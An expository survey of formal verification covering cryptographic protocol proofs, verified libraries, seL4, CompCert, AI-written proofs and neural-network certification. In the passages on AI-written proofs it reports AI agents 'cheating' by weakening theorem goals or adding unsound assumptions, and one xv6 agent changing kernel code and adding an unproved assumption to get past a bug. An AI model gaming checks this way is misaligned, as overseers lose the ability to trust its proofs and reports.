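In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that the phone and router agree on it. Vanhoef and Piessens acknowledged that their attack did not contradict this proof, because the attacker never learns the agreed key. The proof did not model when a phone installs a key or what happens to the counter.

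Secrecy of the key was not enough to keep Wi-Fi users' messages secret, so manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger analysed a much more detailed model, with counters and repeated messages, and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks. Formal methods could therefore handle the problem, but only after someone had found it by other means.

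The designers of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web connections, invited formal analysis before they finished the standard in 2018. In 2016 Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool to find that an attacker could impersonate a client under a proposed extension, and the designers changed the extension. But in 2019 Drucker and Gueron found a case that the proofs had missed. If a device uses the same pre-shared key as both client and server, an attacker can trick it into opening a connection to itself.

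### Timing leaks

The attacker in a standard security game sees only the scheme's intended output, but a real attacker may also measure how long the scheme takes to run. Early code for Kyber, the scheme that became the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, performed divisions whose duration depended on secret values. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), this was enough to leak secret keys. Koblitz and Menezes, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list such side channels among the failures of inadequate definitions.

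Defenders respond by extending the definition. Code is "constant-time" if secrets do not affect which instructions the processor executes, which memory addresses it uses or how long any instruction takes. This is observational determinism again, with the instructions and addresses counted as visible output. *mlkem-native*, an ML-KEM library used by Amazon Web Services, has machine-checked proofs of this property for its hand-written assembly code.

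Proving that code in a higher-level language is constant-time would not be enough, because an optimising compiler can turn it into code that branches on a secret. A constant-time proof also does not cover power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal keys too.

### Verified cryptographic code

Researchers have also built cryptographic libraries with machine-checked proofs about the code itself. One of the largest is HACL*, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that HACL*'s 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

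Researchers have extended the proof for ML-KEM from the security game to the processor's instructions. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a random key, and in the game the attacker must tell the real key from an unrelated one. Earlier work proved the scheme secure under its hardness assumption and showed that a program in the language Jasmin implements it. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire et al., 2025) then proved that compiling the program preserves its security. The theorem is a reduction that converts any attack on the assembly code into one on the source program. The messaging app Signal uses this implementation. The theorem assumes that the processor model is accurate and does not cover side channels.

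Microsoft has taken the opposite approach of verifying code that its engineers had already written. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, though much of it is still experimental. AI agents wrote the proofs and the proof assistant Lean checked them. People still had to review the theorem statements, because the agents sometimes tried to "cheat" by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions.

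The work exposed errors, including one in a function that returns SHA-3 hash output in pieces. If a call began partway through an eight-byte block, the function overwrote bytes it had just written. Programs that asked for all the output at once never triggered the bug. An agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's engineers had independently found the same bug by comparing implementations.

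Another error was in code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of numbers were equal and 0 otherwise. It combined all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracted 1 and shifted the result right by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned a nonzero value for most unequal lists. The program could then return a value that depended on the secret instead of rejecting a tampered ciphertext.

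Apple had a similar experience with ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Apple's proof work revealed a missing step that could produce incorrect output in rare cases and that ordinary tests would probably not have caught.

### Defects in verified libraries

Libcrux, a library from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, combines verified and unverified code. The GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) reports that an unverified fallback routine corrupted SHA-3 results on some ARM processors, which led to wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that a byte-order bug involving versions of the code for different hardware caused decryption failures in Signal, which uses both libcrux and the Jasmin code. It lists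 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs.

Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, replied the same day with three examples in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). CE Labs is the firm's name for Cryspen, and the firm publishes a library that competes with one of Cryspen's. The first example was a wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, which expands a one-bit value of 0 to 832 instead of the 0 given by the standard. Another specification omitted a required conversion between two representations of a polynomial. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

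The running code was correct in both specification cases, so the errors did not endanger users. But a completed proof would have failed because the code and the specification disagreed. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the default build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and no automated process turned on the slow checks. The project's documentation still listed the affected modules as verified. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. If Symbolic Software's account of the build settings is right, that safeguard did not cover these modules.

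In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) also attacks hax, which translates libcrux's code into the language used for its proofs. He wrote five deliberately insecure examples that pass functional tests and that hax translates without a warning. They show that a dishonest programmer could exploit hax, but not that anyone has done so in libcrux.

Other verified libraries have had problems too. A conference notice, ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), says that the method chosen for mlkem-native failed to catch certain integer overflows. Testing can catch some errors that proofs miss. In *Roughly one in twelve*, bshastry compared five ML-KEM libraries in about 181 million automated checks and found no disagreement between libcrux and mlkem-native. Such a comparison cannot detect a mistake that all five libraries share, such as a misreading of the standard.

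## Software proved correct and the assumptions behind it

Researchers have also proved properties of operating systems, compilers and distributed databases. They mostly use one of two methods. In model checking, a program searches every state a system can reach. In interactive proof, a person or program writes a mathematical argument and a computer checks each step.

### Model checking

A model checker needs a description of a system's states and steps, and a property such as "two trains are never on the same stretch of track". For a safety property, it works as follows:

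1. Put the starting states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and stop if it is a bad one. Otherwise, work out every state the system could reach from it in one step.
3. Add the states that have not come up before to the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

If the checker gets through the whole list without finding a bad state, no run of the system can reach one, and nobody has had to write a proof. If it does find one, it can retrace the steps that led there, which gives the programmer a complete example of the failure.

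Model checking's main problem is state explosion. Each extra yes/no variable can double the number of states, so 100 variables allow up to 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Even at one bit per state, a record of the states visited could take more than 10^17 terabytes. Many systems reach only a small fraction of their possible states, and some checkers save space by describing large sets of states with a single formula, but large programs still have too many states for these tools to handle.

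One response is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the property. Suppose a buffer holds up to ten messages of 64 bits each. A full buffer can have 2^640 different contents, but whether it overflows depends only on the number of messages, which has 11 possible values. The simplified model must allow every run of the real system, so if no run of the model violates the property, no run of the real system does either. But the model may allow runs that the real system cannot produce, and if one of those violates the property, the checker raises a false alarm. The programmer or the checker then has to put some detail back and try again.

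Another response is bounded search, which checks only a fixed number of steps, such as the first 20. The checker turns the question "Can a bad state occur within 20 steps?" into a large logical formula and passes it to a solver. This is a good way to find bugs, but it cannot rule out a failure after step 20.

### Invariants and proof assistants

A proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant. This loop divides a whole number a by a positive whole number b, using only subtraction:

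```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

For a = 17 and b = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3. The specification is that, at the end, a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

The invariant is that a = qb + r and r ≥ 0. It holds at the start, when q = 0 and r = a. Each round preserves the equation because (q + 1)b + (r − b) = qb + r, and r stays non-negative because a round begins only if r ≥ b. The loop stops only when r < b, which is the last part of the specification. It does stop, because r falls by at least 1 each round. If b were 0, the invariant would still hold, but the loop would run forever.

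In a large program, the invariants may involve hundreds of facts about every data structure, and people can easily overlook a case, so they use proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Each has a small core, or kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. The rest of the assistant can include elaborate search programs or AI models, because the core rejects any faulty proof they produce. Lean (2026) lists several independently written cores for its language, so users can check the same proof with more than one.

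### The seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that handles only basic tasks, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the C code meets the kernel's specification.

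The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. At that rate, proving a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

The main theorem, functional correctness, is that the C code does only what the specification allows. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and a more detailed design between it and the code. They defined which states of the code match which states of the specification. For example, the specification might describe waiting programs as a list, while the code links records by their memory addresses. The team proved that if the code and the specification start in matching states, then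 for any step the code takes, the specification allows a step that leads to a matching state. By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. The theorem also rules out whole classes of error, including the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit, as seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains.

seL4 describes later proofs that extended the result down to machine code and up to security properties. On some processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without permission), availability and confidentiality. A program can break a secrecy requirement by removing runs that its specification allows, so the team had to remove choices that the specification had left open before proving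 confidentiality.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted assumptions, meaning everything the proofs take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a valid initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including its store of recent address translations.
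- The team found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle does not check that their list is complete.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, attackers use only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.
- Isabelle's logic is consistent, and Isabelle checked the proof correctly. The developers consider a failure here very unlikely.

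The security theorems also depend on how people set the system up. If an engineer gives two programs permission to write to each other's memory, seL4 will not isolate them from each other.

seL4's developers report that since 2009 nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines long. In that time they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the parts that depend on assumptions about the hardware and compiler. They also found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, such as the multicore version. This is the developers' own account, but the comparison is informative because both kinds of code come from the same project.

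Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists multicore support, real-time scheduling and protection against timing leaks as work in progress. The gap in multicore support matters because most modern computers have several cores. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check that the specification describes what they intended.

### The CompCert compiler

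A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output.

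"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were outside its proof. Six were in the unverified front end, which reads C code. For example, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong in some programs because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Another two came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce −44,432 where the smallest possible value was −32,768. The assembler rejected these instructions.

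CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the early-2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. They found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but never in CompCert's. Random tests cannot prove that CompCert has no errors, and Regehr, one of the researchers, later noted that confidence in it also depends on whether its formal models of C and the processor are right.

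### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if some of them crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests and simulating unreliable networks and disks.

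| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved part and the operating system or network | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithms require a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment destroyed data. Another crash occurred in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. The proof set no limit on memory, but a function ran out of memory if a server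 fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

The tool bugs could have hidden any error. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover failed to start. The build tool read the first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the second, which reported the crash. It then approved every program, including one that asserted a false statement. The fault was outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning.

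Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to turn off the check for duplicate requests. The program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover duplicates and did not consider this a bug, since an application could remove them itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The original program handled duplicates correctly, but a later programmer could have broken this without any warning from the verifier.

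The study gives good evidence that verification works where people apply it. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols that keep the computers consistent, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component can fail only if the code has a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching one that hides it, while a single mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified interface code.

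But users need the whole system to work, and a correct protocol does not help a customer who loses data. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, in systems meant to keep running. The results cover only three prototypes, so we cannot infer from them how often verified systems fail in general.

The evidence favours verifying more of the system and testing the rest. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no interface bugs. The researchers also built tests for the unverified parts, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. It is less clear whether verification is worth its cost. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether it is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

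### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Proof assistants suit AI models because the assistant's core rejects any invalid proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. In an early test described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

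Success rates in 2026 studies depend heavily on the model, the number of attempts and the difficulty of the theorems. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. The best model proved 12, and three models proved none. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a system called AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.7 per cent) from the seL4 project, with up to 256 attempts at each. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6 per cent on seL4 theorems. It also reports that working with the AI reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 per cent on average.

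The strongest models now solve nearly all of some benchmarks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on writing programs with proofs in Lean for 423 specifications. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent with up to 50 model calls per specification, and Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 proved every Rocq lemma in the study without help from an expert.

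Verifying a whole codebase is harder than proving one lemma. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build entire verified repositories, reports 82 full solutions in 344 runs. Most of the work was writing proofs. GPT-5.5's code reached a stable median of 65 lines within half an hour, and its proofs then grew from 883 to 1,077 lines. Other agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out.

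The largest project is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, using Claude Code agents to write the proof. It has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of code, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

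The top-level theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the compiler's output. It also covers several cores running at once and devices that write directly to memory, which the seL4 proofs leave out.

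Its guarantees are weaker in other ways. The theorem does not cover confidentiality, whereas seL4's proofs do. It is also a pure safety property, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does print. They also rely on a hardware model that allows less reordering of memory operations than RISC-V, the processor design xv6 runs on. They tested the model against an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor.

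Comparing 102 days directly with seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading, because the xv6 project could use logical tools and a processor model that did not exist in 2009. The researchers also did much of the design, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at finishing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications about the raw contents of disk blocks, which became too complicated to prove until the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead.

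*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a smaller project that took even less human labour. One researcher guided Claude Opus 5.5 agents that wrote a simple JavaScript engine and a proof for its RISC-V version in four weeks. The engine translates programs into machine code as they run. For a version that runs on Intel-type processors, one agent wrote the specifications and divided the proofs among 22 others.

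Unverified code has also become cheaper to write. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but as of February 2026 nobody had proved it correct.

### Why cheaper proofs do not supply the specification

A proof assistant checks that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. If the specification for the division loop left out the condition r < b, a program that set q to 0 and r to a, then stopped, would satisfy it. An AI could instantly produce a valid proof of this.

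AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This theorem alone does not require any compression, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The library does compress files, and the agents also proved other facts about it and ran its test suite.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent attack the library with 105 million automated tests. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the archive unpacker, which had not been proved correct. The file gave the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. When Lean's runtime added 24 to that number, the result wrapped around to 23, so the runtime set aside far too little memory. Every Lean proof about running code depends on the runtime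 being correct.

In the xv6 project, one theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash. It assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files a user had saved. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was done. They then proved a proper version. Another agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug it had not recognised.

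*SWE-Proof* (2026) measures how much a specification matters, using 500 real problems from software projects, each with a formal specification. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes, a quarter of those that passed the projects' tests violated the specification on some input. A structured description in English did not solve this, but a correct formal specification raised the share of problems solved from 85 to 95 per cent.

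These specifications came from an automated process that started with a known correct fix, which new software doesn't have. An AI can draft a specification from a request in English, but someone still has to judge whether the draft matches what people want. The dispute over IronFleet shows that experts can disagree about this even when they agree on what the code does.

Proofs that are easier to produce can still help people find mistakes in a specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave agents a rough specification and expected the proof to fail, because the failure showed which cases they had missed. They also reduced the number of specifications they had to trust. The proof of the screen-output theorem uses the specifications of individual functions only as intermediate steps, and it fails if they don't fit together.

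Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code until it found a version that ignored duplicate requests and still passed. This took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function. In a proof assistant such as Rocq, changing a program usually means changing its proof, so thousands of attempts would have been impractical when people wrote every proof by hand. AI agents could make such tests feasible, but a person would still have to decide which of the versions that pass are wrong.

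## Certifying the behaviour of neural networks

A proof about a kernel or a compiler can follow its programmers' reasons for writing each line. A trained neural network carries out a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Because nobody chose these numbers individually, a proof about the network can't rely on such reasons.

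The specification is a problem too. People want a car's camera system to recognise every pedestrian, but nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. (Anyone who could would not need to train a network.)

### Local robustness

Researchers most often check a property called local robustness instead. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius r, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

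The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. If the input is a picture and r = 1/255, an attacker may raise or lower every colour value by one brightness step out of 255. A proof of the formula for a given x and r is called a robustness certificate.

The formula starts from one picture and requires the network's answer to stay the same for every picture close to it. It is exact because it doesn't define a pedestrian. A carefully chosen change too small for people to notice can alter a neural network's answer, and the formula also addresses this known weakness.

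Trying every nearby picture is impossible. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1466 pictures to check.

A network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is perfectly robust even when it is wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within the radius.

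Robustness in general is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs of a network. Local robustness fixes the input x for one of those runs, so a checker can compute f(x) once and then consider the other inputs one at a time. Global robustness requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked global robustness by putting two copies of a network side by side, much as Clarkson and Schneider do for 2-safety properties, but they succeeded only with small networks.

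### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex is an algorithm for verifying networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either on (z is positive and the unit outputs z) or off (the unit outputs 0). Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method can quickly determine whether any input violates the property being verified, but n units have 2^n possible on/off patterns.

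Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed violation, by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they turned logical formulas into networks. For example, "a or b or c" becomes

1 − relu(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A further unit adds up the results for all n clauses of a formula. The total can reach n only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, so a verifier that could always answer quickly would also solve a famously hard logic problem quickly. (Extra ReLUs force each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

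Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which the prototype replaced with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong answer in a situation they did not cover.

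Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by working out how large or small each unit's input can be. If the smallest possible value is positive, the unit is always on. The algorithm tries both states of a unit only when it has repeatedly failed to determine its state in other ways, and each choice narrows the range of inputs to other units. Fixing about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

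For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that they never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It proved another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the specification was wrong, because the failure is acceptable given that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

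Tests of local robustness took much longer at larger radii. At one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to certify robustness within a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

These proofs cover only the advice a network gives. Proving that aircraft following that advice will not collide would also require a model of how they fly. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they could not guarantee that its answers were sound.

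### Bound propagation

Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of searching through patterns. The simplest, interval arithmetic, starts with the lowest and highest value of each input, computes the lowest and highest possible output of each unit in the first layer, and does the same for each later layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the network is robust.

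Interval arithmetic takes little more work than running the network a few times, but it loses information. For example, a network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) using two separate units always outputs 0. For x between 0 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives the difference a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. It keeps a range for each unit but not the fact that both units receive the same x, so it cannot prove even that the output never exceeds 0.3. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

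Linear bound propagation keeps more information by bounding each unit with formulas in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) equals x, and x − x is exactly 0.

Precision suffers again when a unit can be either on or off. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu(x) has a kink at 0, and the method has to enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, which touches the curve at both ends. The lower line can be ax, for any slope a between 0 and 1. The difference between the two units is then at most

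(x + 1)/2 − ax.

The best choice is a = 1/2, which makes this bound 1/2 for every x. By symmetry, the output is at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the interval result, but still too wide to show that the output never exceeds 0.3. The tool α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, automatically adjusts slopes like a to make the bounds as tight as it can.

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, since its bounds can be too wide but never too narrow.

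### Branch and bound

Verifiers recover the lost precision by dividing the problem into cases:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming in one case that a chosen ReLU is on and in the other that it is off.
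4. Repeat these steps for each case until every case has a proof, one has a violation, or time runs out.

In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. Both units are off below 0, where the output is 0 − 0, and on above 0, where it is x − x. With interval arithmetic, the verifier would have to divide the range from 0 to 1 into four equal pieces to show that the output never exceeds 0.3, because a piece of width 1/4 gives an upper bound of 1/4.

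A verifier that splits on ReLUs always reaches an answer if it has unlimited time and exact arithmetic, because n ReLUs have only finitely many on/off patterns. In the worst case it has to check all 2^n of them. Good bounds help because they can settle a case containing many patterns in a single step.

### The VNN-COMP competitions

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which every task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 25 sets of tasks, including ACAS Xu and VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Seven tools finished, and α,β-CROWN won, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

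It won again the next year, against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, about 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to VGGNet16's 138 million.

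The results for individual sets show how much difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
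| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu task within a limit of about two minutes per task, although Reluplex had needed hours or days for some of the same properties. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vehicle networks, for example, can be very large, but only five numbers vary: the distance to the vehicle and four that control the scenery. Verifiers can do somewhat better than the CIFAR-100 result suggests, because the set's organisers had removed pictures that basic bound propagation could certify.

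Verifiers can prove many more properties when they split a problem into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for violations and uses linear bound propagation but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

Some tasks tested properties other than robustness, such as whether a network that predicts power flows respects a grid's limits, or whether a database component gives larger outputs for larger inputs. In the VGGNet16 tasks, the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, so a certificate for a network of that size may cover only a very small set of inputs.

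Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. One set of tasks used networks trained in this way for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. With a radius of 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design with a radius of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. The competition deliberately included some of these hard cases in the set, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the set's 60 tasks.

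### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers are large programs, and few have been proved correct. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted one such answer from α,β-CROWN and 955 from Agate, a new tool whose developer attributes the number partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

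The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it settled only 56 fewer tasks than the winner. This good record doesn't prove that the tool is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers and accept a proof that one tool reports unless another tool finds a violation.

Two sets of tasks address this gap. One consists of networks built from logical formulas with known answers, using constructions similar to those in the Reluplex hardness proof. The other contains deliberately hidden violations that ordinary searches tend to miss. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

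Rounding can also cause a network to violate a property that has been proved. Most verification methods model networks in exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change the result slightly. If an output must stay below 0 and its exact maximum is −0.00005, a verifier can prove the property. Rounding in the program that runs the network may still push the computed output just above 0.

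Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require exact inputs and a fixed program for running the network. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the fixed program also rounds its results.

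### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies robustness without examining the inside of a network. It builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify a picture, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one and most of f's answers stay the same.

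Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the picture can move before the result of the vote might change. If f gives the most common answer with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives that answer everywhere within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

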